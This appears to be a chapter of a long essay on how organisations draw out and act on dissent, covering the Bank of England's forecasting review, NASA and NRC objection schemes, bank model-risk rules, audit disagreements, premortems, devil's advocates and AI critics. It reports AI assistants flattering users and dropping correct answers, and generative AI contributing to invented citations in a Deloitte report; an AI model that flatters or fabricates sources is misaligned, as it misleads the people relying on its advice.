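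If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor must also write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the committee is doing about it. The first letter came in April 2007. The letter is due whether or not anyone made a mistake.

These arrangements didn't stop the committee from badly underestimating inflation, which reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's recent forecasts had been poor but not much worse than those of other central banks. It was more critical of the Bank's forecasting system. The central economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, and some of the software was out of date. Staff relied on makeshift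 fixes and adjustments based on judgement, which made the system so unwieldy that they struggled to produce model-based alternatives to the main forecast.

Staff at the Bank constantly corrected what COMPASS produced, so this wasn't automation bias in its usual form. But the corrections also made it harder to see how badly the model was doing. The Bank published one central forecast as the committee's collective view, and although members could vote differently, they all started from the same figures. The external members bring different experience, but a shared forecast that misses the persistence of inflation can mislead all nine members at once, and a vote can then do little to correct the error.

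Bernanke recommended replacing or thoroughly overhauling COMPASS, regularly studying past forecast errors, and publishing alternative scenarios to reduce the emphasis on the central forecast. The Bank committed to acting on all twelve of his recommendations. Its May 2025 Monetary Policy Report included one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a short statement from each member explaining their vote, so readers can tell whether two members who voted the same way did so for the same reason. Improving the forecast is harder than improving communication, though, and the work on models and data was always going to take years.

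### Which schemes change decisions

The schemes give an objector very different amounts of power.

| Scheme | Who may object | Grounds | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial direction | Accounting officer | Spending fails one of four tests | The minister | Both letters, unless confidential |
| NASA formal dissent | Anyone | Serious disagreement with a decision already made | Successive managers, up to the administrator | Usually nothing |
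| NRC non-concurrence | Staff involved in a document | Disagreement with the draft | The person who signs it | Sometimes the objection |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Staff | Disagreement with an established position | A senior manager, after a panel reports | The file, if the objector agrees |
| Dissent Channel | State Department staff | Foreign policy | The existing policymakers | Nothing, unless it leaks |
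| Monetary Policy Committee | Its nine members | Any view of the right interest rate | The majority | Every vote, with reasons |

Of these procedures, only the Monetary Policy Committee's lets outsiders see dissent change a decision, as one member's first choice did in August 2025. The NASA and NRC procedures can reverse a decision because someone has to investigate the objection and rule on it, but neither agency's rules guarantee a better judge than the original one. Ministerial directions probably have most of their effect before anyone writes a letter, when ministers drop or amend proposals. The Dissent Channel mainly records disagreement. It may sometimes have changed opinions inside the department, but its confidentiality makes that almost impossible to establish.

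How often the objector wins is a poor basis for ranking the schemes, because they suit different kinds of decisions. A committee with nine equal votes suits a repeated decision about a single number, but it would suit a rescue in orbit or a change in foreign policy much less well, since somebody has to direct the people carrying it out. The number of cases is just as hard to interpret. A department with no directions for four years may have had excellent policies, persuasive officials or officials who were too frightened to object.

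### What carries over to AI-informed decisions

A company could adopt the accounting officer's duty almost unchanged if it wrote a test suited to forecasts. For example, the finance director might have to object in writing whenever a decision depends on a margin smaller than the AI system's average error. At the oven company, the closure left a margin of about 2.6%, less than half the system's average error, so the finance director would have had to object instead of having to decide whether to challenge the COO. The COO could still have gone ahead, but only by signing a statement accepting the risk.

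Under HM Treasury's rules, an accounting officer may ask another organisation for written assurance that its analysis is robust, but must still make the final judgement personally. A company can ask an AI vendor or its own data team for the same assurance. It should cover the executive's intended use, since a model that predicts next month's orders well may be poor at predicting demand after a factory closes.

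NASA's requirement for a well-supported argument can be harder to meet when the dispute is about an AI forecast. An engineer who disputes a thruster test can usually get the test data, but a sales director who disputes an AI forecast may not have the prompts, the discarded runs or the access needed to run it again, and the decision owner's team may control all of them. Somebody not funded by that team should be responsible for getting this material for the objector, as NASA's technical authorities do with engineering data. Otherwise the demand for evidence will favour whoever has the software. The company also has to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, or objectors will have to prove a plan unsafe, as some did over Starliner.

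The Bank's experience suggests keeping the model's original output alongside every human adjustment, with a record of who made it and why. The company can then compare both versions with the actual results. Without the original output, the company can end up keeping a bad model because people quietly correct its errors, or blaming a good model for errors that people introduced.

The timing of these procedures is the hardest part to transfer to companies that use AI agents. A differing professional opinion can take months, and NASA's formal dissent begins only after a decision. Both can still be useful when engineers have weeks before the next launch or a plant will run for another decade. An AI agent may act on a decision immediately, so a company borrowing either procedure would need to add a hold on irreversible steps, like the one in the oven company's charter.

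## Independent challenge in banks and audit firms

Banks and audit firms pay some people mainly to challenge their colleagues' work, unlike NASA's dissenting engineers, whose main job is building spacecraft, or Maria Park, who was running a corporate development department when she warned her chief executive. Both also have rules about whom these reviewers report to, what they must write down and what they can stop. Banks have used statistical models to approve loans and measure risk for decades, so they were debating how to challenge a computer's output long before chatbots.

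### The three lines model

Most large banks, and many other companies, divide this work into three lines. The first line is the people who run the business, such as lenders and traders, who remain responsible for the risks they take. The second line includes the risk and compliance departments, which advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee of directors who don't work for the company. At the oven company, the COO is in the first line, the finance analyst who reviews the AI forecast is doing second-line work, and the head of internal audit, who later compares the forecast with actual orders, is in the third.

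The Three Lines Model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The IIA (2020) published the version that most companies know, and replaced it on 8 July 2026 with a Statement of Position. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure but covers accountability and independence in more depth.

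An internal auditor needs to be able to tell a chief executive that nobody checked a forecast without being sacked for it. The earlier version of the IIA's guidance therefore made the board responsible for hiring and firing the head of internal audit and for approving and funding the audit plan. The board also meets the head of audit without managers present. Auditors have unrestricted access to the people and data they need, which for an AI-informed decision ought to include the prompts and the discarded runs.

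Some rules protect second-line objections too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, adopted guidelines for large banks in 2014. Under these, the OCC wants independent risk managers to design the bank's written framework for controlling risk and to tell the board about significant cases in which their view of a risk differs from the chief executive's. Park had no such duty at Krafton. If she had, the directors would have heard her warning without her having to decide whether to approach them without Changhan Kim's knowledge.

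These reporting lines protect people less than they appear to on an organisation chart. Second-line staff help managers make decisions, so the IIA described them as "never fully independent", whoever they report to. A risk manager who helped write the prompt for an AI analysis will find it awkward to condemn the answer. The head of internal audit can also report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. Some companies give the head of audit second-line duties, such as compliance, and then need someone else to audit that work. The new statement calls for safeguards in such cases.

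A reporting line is also useless when nobody holds the job. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. In April that year, the bank changed its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's collapse in 2023 found that the change was poorly supported and made the risk from rising interest rates look smaller without reducing it. A chief risk officer might have approved the change anyway, but the bank lacked the person best placed to take an objection to the board.

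Internal auditors stay independent partly by not making management's decisions, so they usually can't stop a decision themselves. They can report a weak forecast to the audit committee, but they rely on the directors to act. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports risk managers' warning that the US is substituting auditors for government supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. Colleagues may well tell an auditor less if they expect her notes to end up with a regulator.

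### Effective challenge in US banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risks of models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

The regulators thought effective challenge depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the model's developers and if the bank's pay and culture reward them for finding faults. They need enough technical skill to criticise the model properly. Their influence comes from explicit authority, their standing in the bank and the support of senior management.

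SR 11-7 also warned that people who use a model, though they often notice odd results, are less likely to question a result that benefits them. An executive who wants to make an acquisition is therefore a poor judge of the forecast that supports it, however well she knows the business.

Within a year, a challenge under this guidance failed at JPMorgan. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office was exceeding a limit on how much it might lose on a bad day. A new model roughly halved the estimate. The office needed approval for the model from the bank's separate model review group, and got it. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the office had pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average,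 which probably halved the model's measure of volatility. The office lost at least $6.2 billion on its trades, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair. The model made the position look safer while traders were adding to it, though it didn't cause all of the loss.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but is less demanding of banks.

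| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What a challenger needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made |
| Separating reviewers from developers | Useful, though actions and outcomes matter more | Rigour matters, not organisational structure |
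| Reviewing models in use | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Ignoring the guidance | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for this alone |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new definition of effective challenge leaves out pay and culture, although the agencies still mention conflicts of interest between developers and validators. The agencies can also still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The change spares banks from reviewing trivial models every year, but it also makes it harder for challengers to persuade an impatient executive by saying that the regulator expects the review.

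The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, from their model risk guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults, but not a chatbot's memo recommending that the bank buy a competitor. The agencies expect the bank's general risk management to determine what controls such a memo needs. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

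Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies oversee about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI. On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" to mean roughly all AI.

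The OCC's supervisory framework (2026) lists internal audit and independent challenge among sixteen things for examiners to consider. It suggests classifying AI by the harm a failure could do rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start a payment might need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This is sensible, provided examiners remember that an internal draft can inform a major decision, as a board paper proposing a merger does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

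### How auditors record and settle disagreements

The collapse of the energy company Enron strongly influenced the rules on how external auditors handle disagreement. Carl Bass belonged to a group of experts at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, that advised audit teams on difficult questions. He objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the team auditing Enron overruled him. In early 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from its Enron work. Documents that a congressional committee released in 2002 showed that some of the audit team's memos wrongly recorded him as agreeing.

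The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to regulate the auditors of listed companies, requires members of an audit team to speak up if they disagree about something significant to the accounts. The team must document disagreements about its final conclusions on significant matters and explain how it resolved them. Anyone who still disagrees should add that to the audit file, which the firm keeps for seven years and PCAOB inspectors can read.

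Under international auditing standards, the partner in charge can't date the audit report until the firm has resolved any difference of opinion within the team, or between the team and the experts it consulted. With the client waiting for its accounts, this puts pressure on the partner to deal with an objection, but also on a junior auditor who raised one to drop it.

The engagement quality reviewer, usually another partner, has the strongest power. They examine the audit team's most important judgements but have no part in making them. In the US, a firm can't let a client use an audit report until this reviewer approves it. The reviewer must refuse if they know of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence or the wrong overall conclusion. At most firms, nobody can review an audit they led in either of the previous two years. A company could adopt a similar veto, on similarly narrow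 grounds, for the analysis behind a large acquisition. Two weaknesses are that the reviewer usually shares in the same firm's profits and relies heavily on a file the audit team put together.

When a listed company's auditor leaves or is dismissed, US law requires the company to announce the change within four business days. The company must also describe any disagreement from roughly the past two years that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report if it had not been settled. This includes disagreements that were settled. The outgoing auditor then writes a public letter saying whether the company's account is right.

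In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro, saying it was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. Super Micro's share price fell by about a third on the day it disclosed the resignation. A special committee of the board later reported no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor approved the accounts. An auditor's objection has great force when it is made public, but it can harm the company before anyone has established whether it is justified.

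A similar rule covers directors. When a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this is the reason, the company must describe the dispute and publish any letter the director wrote about it. All seven independent directors of the genetic-testing company 23andMe resigned together in September 2024 because they disagreed with the chief executive about the company's future, and investors could read their letter. But the rule doesn't require disclosure when a director cites "other commitments" as the reason for leaving, or loses the argument and stays.

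### The Deloitte Australia report

A welfare review in Australia shows how an independent reviewer's own checks can fail. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine whether the system behind its rules for welfare recipients was working as intended. The system automates penalties, and the contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department was paying for independent challenge, but the approval rules for audit reports didn't apply because the review wasn't an audit of accounts. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

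On 22 August a journalist contacted the department about errors that an academic had found. The report cited two works by Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article the wrong title and, the academic argued, used it to support a point the article didn't make. Fortune (2025) identifies the person who alerted the media as Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, and adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge could find the problem without access to the department's computers because he knew the subject well enough to be suspicious of a book he had never heard of.

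DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that its staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote to Deloitte that it had apologised to her department for the mistakes but had never attributed them to AI. She also noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the contract's value.

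Deloitte then reviewed the report under the direction of its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the case summary, and stood by its findings. The findings may well be sound, since the project mainly compared the system with the department's policies and rules. But Deloitte called its review of the report an "independent review", and a chief risk officer is part of the firm's senior management, so the review fell short of the independence the IIA expects of a third line. Deloitte's letter about the corrections mentioned adding the approved AI tools to the report's methodology, but not the tools that had helped with the citations. DEWR's web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". In October the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that the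 firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

### AI in audit work

In June 2025, before the Deloitte errors came to light, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits and a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The firms tested tools before releasing them to staff, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better or worse. Without such measurements, a partner who doubts a tool can cite only anecdotes when questioning the firm's investment in it. In the US, new PCAOB rules on technology-assisted analysis apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Among other things, auditors must check the reliability of the electronic information they use in these analyses.

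Neither regulator asks external auditors to judge whether an executive made a good decision. Auditors may still test the forecast behind the decision if it affects the accounts. If the oven company closes Eastfield, for example, it may have to reduce the value of the factory's machinery in its accounts, and the auditor will want evidence for the assumptions. Some of the same numbers would then be checked a second time, but probably months after the COO has acted.

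Internal auditors can look earlier and more widely. US bank regulators expect them to judge whether a bank's controls on its models are rigorous, without repeating the validation. For an AI-informed decision, they would check that someone qualified had reviewed the forecast and that the decision owner had answered the objections. It is unclear how many audit departments are ready to do this. When the IIA (2026) and AuditBoard, a software company, surveyed more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America, only four in ten thought their departments were adequately prepared for fraud that uses AI. Fraud is a different problem, but it calls for some of the same skills. In a paper for the IIA's Australian branch, Shah (2026) argues that audit methods designed for manual work are becoming a poor fit for AI-enabled practice.

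The IIA also wants the three lines to coordinate more. In a newsletter for directors, the IIA (2026) quotes its new statement, which describes "integrated assurance" as "a more mature form of coordination". Sharing reviews saves managers from answering the same questions three times. But if the risk department and internal audit both rely on one validation report or the same chatbot, the company loses some of the benefit of having two reviewers. The lines can share the prompts and source data and still form their views separately.

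### When challenge becomes paperwork

Critics have long argued that formal challenge turns into paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described audits as rituals that can reassure people without much scrutiny, as organisations learn to keep the records that auditors look for. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, approved a model with a basic arithmetic error, and Deloitte staff did not follow the firm's review procedures. PCAOB staff found problems with engagement quality reviews at about four in ten of the firms they inspected in 2022.

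AI can now write challenges to an analysis as well as the analysis itself. A model reviewer can ask a chatbot for twelve objections to a forecast and twelve replies, and file them all in one morning.

Companies worry about the burden too. Morrison (2026), in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*, reports that a US association for corporate governance professionals urged the IIA to keep its model conceptual and avoid wording that people might treat as prescriptive. The US bank regulators similarly put rigour ahead of structure. This answers part of the criticism, but rigour is hard to see from outside, and a bank that wants to save money can claim rigour more easily than it can hide the lack of a separate review team.

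The best reply to the critics comes from research on challengers with real standing. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Their measures included whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's, so a bank couldn't get a high score just by producing more documents. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. The study can't prove that the risk chiefs made the difference, because cautious banks may be more willing to pay for a powerful one.

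Written records are also useful. They helped JPMorgan's task force reconstruct how the bad model won approval, and they let Bass show that he had disagreed. A challenge file is worth keeping if it records what the reviewer tested and what changed as a result. At the oven company, a useful entry might record that the finance analyst found 12,000 duplicate orders in the data and the planning analyst reran the forecast, because the audit committee would learn almost nothing from "reviewed and discussed."

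## Ways to draw out disagreement before the decision

A reviewer can find duplicate orders in a data file but can't find a doubt that a colleague hasn't voiced. People hold back because they assume everyone knows what they know, or because the boss has already made his view plain. Some methods for drawing out disagreement bring out information that members of the group already have. Others mainly produce arguments that nobody in the group believes, which can be useful but don't show that people with doubts have voiced them.

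Psychologists study the problem with an exercise called a hidden profile. They divide the facts about several options among a group's members so that nobody's share points to the best option. The group can find it only by combining what its members know. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. In 19 groups every member had all the facts, and all 19 chose the best candidate. The other groups had a hidden profile, and their results depended heavily on whether the members disagreed beforehand.

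| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that did not. Even a mistaken dissenter seems to help, although the difference between the first two rows only just reached statistical significance. Most groups without a correct member still failed.

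### Private judgments before anyone sees the AI output

The decision owner can find out whether people disagree by asking them before the AI output gives everyone the same starting point. Each participant gets the question and the raw data and writes down an estimate or preferred option, how sure they are, and any relevant fact the others may not know. They send their answers to someone other than the decision owner, and that person releases all the answers together with the AI output.

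At the oven company, the sales director would have written about 420,000 ovens and mentioned the hotel chain. The AI system forecast 390,000. Everyone would have seen the gap on 11 January, more than two weeks before the deadline for recorded objections. First judgments also show how far the AI changed people's judgments, as they did in the Nvidia experiment.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. This and two other ways of slowing people down made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they liked the more effective designs less. Choosing an ingredient is also very different from deciding to close a factory,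 so the results may not apply to executive decisions.

Berger and colleagues found in their tiebreaker experiments that writing an answer down can make people stubborn. The estimates should therefore be compared by someone who didn't write any of them.

The chair should also read out the facts before the preferences. One group in the 2006 experiment exchanged preferences, found that everyone favoured the same candidate, and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the information shared in it.

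### Junior members speaking first

One rule is that the chair asks for views in reverse order of seniority and the decision owner speaks last. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from around 200 CE, prescribes a similar order for capital cases, with the least senior judges giving their opinions first.

There is little direct evidence for the rule. *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, describes a European company whose records showed that its board reached consensus quickly, especially when the most senior person spoke first. That fits the theory, but senior people may also speak first on questions where everyone already agrees.

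Having the most junior person speak first achieves little if that person already knows what the boss wants. A slide with the AI's recommendation in bold can reveal that as clearly as a speech from the boss would, particularly if the boss commissioned the analysis. Going first is also uncomfortable for someone whose bonus depends on the people who speak next.

A safer approach is to ask junior staff what they know before asking what they would do. "What have you seen at Eastfield that isn't in the forecast?" is easier to answer than "Should we close it?" It also helps to tell the group which subjects each member knows about. Collins's *Improving deliberation* cites a 1995 experiment in which labelling members as experts helped groups bring out information that only one person held.

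### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in 2007. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every cause they can think of, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one cause each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

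The method gives people permission to criticise. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then pointed out that it wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein has the project manager read out the first cause, but a company that wants juniors to speak freely could have them go first.

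In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature thin and corrects its most popular statistic. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the 1989 experiment he cited, people listed about 30% more reasons, but the researchers didn't assess their quality.

A later experiment that Collins describes did measure quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results, and the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the real project behind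 the exercise.

People who identify a risk may still not act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on bad luck and other things outside their control, and didn't make them more likely to take action to improve their results. Participants were individuals working on their own goals, so the studies offer little evidence about whether a team would share information. They do suggest that a named person should check each cause on the list by a set date. If the list includes "the market turned", for example, that person could find out which customers are cutting their orders.

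People should write their own lists before asking a chatbot for one. Otherwise the chatbot's list may look complete, as ChatGPT's did to the executives at Giesswein.

### The assigned devil's advocate

Before the meeting, the chair appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option and gives them the analysis and time to prepare. The advocate presents the best case against the proposal, and its supporters have to answer.

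The studies appear to conflict because they made different comparisons. Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk explain in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that the usual alternative in this research was an expert's advice with no built-in conflict. Executives who read an AI recommendation that nobody has criticised are in roughly the same position, so Schwenk's finding suggests that a devil's advocate might help them.

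Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's messages were all scripted. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some versions, a third used the same arguments for a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view.

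Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. Sincere dissenters prompted better results than devil's advocates, even when everyone knew that the advocate truly held the view they had been told to argue. Nemeth's explanation, in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, while nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. A chair who knows that the finance director opposes an acquisition should therefore not ask her to "play devil's advocate", because that invites everyone to treat her real objection as an exercise.

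Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), an experimental study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, also found that a real difference of opinion prevented this better than a devil's advocate did.

Devil's advocates can help a group share what it knows. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) used a task where each member held a different clue, and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that just talked. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out.

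Sincere dissent has drawbacks too, and they may be larger among executives than among strangers in a laboratory. Rice Business reports research linking disagreement over strategy among senior managers to worse decisions and weaker company performance. The two sides stop trusting each other and stop considering new information. Struggling companies also have more to argue about, so poor performance may cause some of the disagreement. Even so, the research is a good reason to collect disagreements in writing and discuss the facts behind them, rather than stage an argument between two directors.

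### Israel's permanent devil's advocates

Israel's military intelligence directorate has an office whose job is to disagree with its analysts. The directorate created it after the 1973 war, when analysts had dismissed signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced officers in the office wrote papers arguing against the analysts' assessments and sent them directly to the head of the directorate and other important decision-makers.

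In 2023 the prevailing view was that Hamas didn't want a war. Israeli press reports say that the head of the devil's advocate office, whose job was to challenge such views, questioned this one in written warnings in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. The warnings did not change anything in time.

Sincere dissent failed as well. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative".

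A permanent office can make sure that somebody writes the opposing case and that senior people receive it, but it can't make them believe it. Readers who expect the office to object to everything may find it hard to recognise the objection that matters. Nobody outside can judge how good the office's warnings usually were without a list of those that proved wrong. A company that sets up a similar team should decide in advance what a serious warning will trigger, such as a search for new evidence or a hold on the decision.

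### AI as the critic

An AI critic has no career to risk by disagreeing, so it seems well suited to playing devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 350 people in 120 groups. Each person first judged privately whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The group then saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case. In some groups, a separate critic based on GPT-3.5 challenged either the prediction or the majority's view. It either asked a few questions at the start or argued throughout the discussion.

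Of these four versions, only the one that kept arguing against the model's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and barely reached statistical significance. None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups followed the model when it was wrong. Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest, so a company that judges AI critics by how well people think they did might drop the most effective one.

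GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a more recent experiment had better results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile about candidates for an academic job. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that a message would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, but it wasn't told how the candidates compared. With its help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

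The groups received all three kinds of help, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocacy. When the AI wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, instead of 1.7. When it wrote to each member separately, the increase was too small to be significant, but accuracy rose just as much. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last mistaken member, which is useful but different from drawing out dissent.

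No participant in either experiment had a superior. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The instructions led the juniors to prefer a bolder option. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

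The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But when the AI passed on the juniors' own objections, their sense of safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale, partly because they watched the seniors ignore their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained. Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved decisions. Still, the result is a reason not to use a chatbot to hide who is objecting, because the objection then loses the weight it would carry coming from a colleague.

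### AI advisers that flatter

An AI system told to object will object to good plans as well as bad ones. Without that instruction, the risk is often that it agrees too readily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants gave warmer feedback on writing when users said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when users questioned them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them. Newer models may flatter less, but it isn't safe to assume that they don't flatter.

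Boards may already be relying on this kind of agreement. Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich, who interviewed more than 50 board leaders, describe two cases in Board Agenda. A Finnish chair asked ChatGPT to review the outcome of a two-day strategy retreat. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the directors more confident. If it had seen their conclusions first, the match was weak evidence that they were right. Claude's review was more useful to a Dutch chair. It confirmed three of her board's four conclusions, and the directors went back to debate the fourth.

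Executives can run a simple test by opening two new conversations with the AI system, saying in one that the company prefers to close Eastfield and in the other that it prefers to keep it open, and asking for an assessment of each plan. If the system endorses both, its approval gives the executives no reason to choose either. When they ask for criticism, they should leave out which option the chief executive prefers and ask for claims that a person can check.

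### An AI system that measured a board's discussions

The company in the Institute of Directors' article used AI to show directors how they behaved. Brandon Hutcheson, who works for the technology firm HSO and took part in the project, described it at the institute's AI forum. The company is nearly 200 years old and mostly family-owned. Its board was considering a €140 million plan to automate two factories and what to do with €600 million in reserves.

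For six months the AI system only recorded meetings and read the board's papers, including directors' private notes. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts but not voiced them. Two long-serving executives had produced more than 80% of the forward-looking figures, and colleagues challenged a figure less the longer its author had served.

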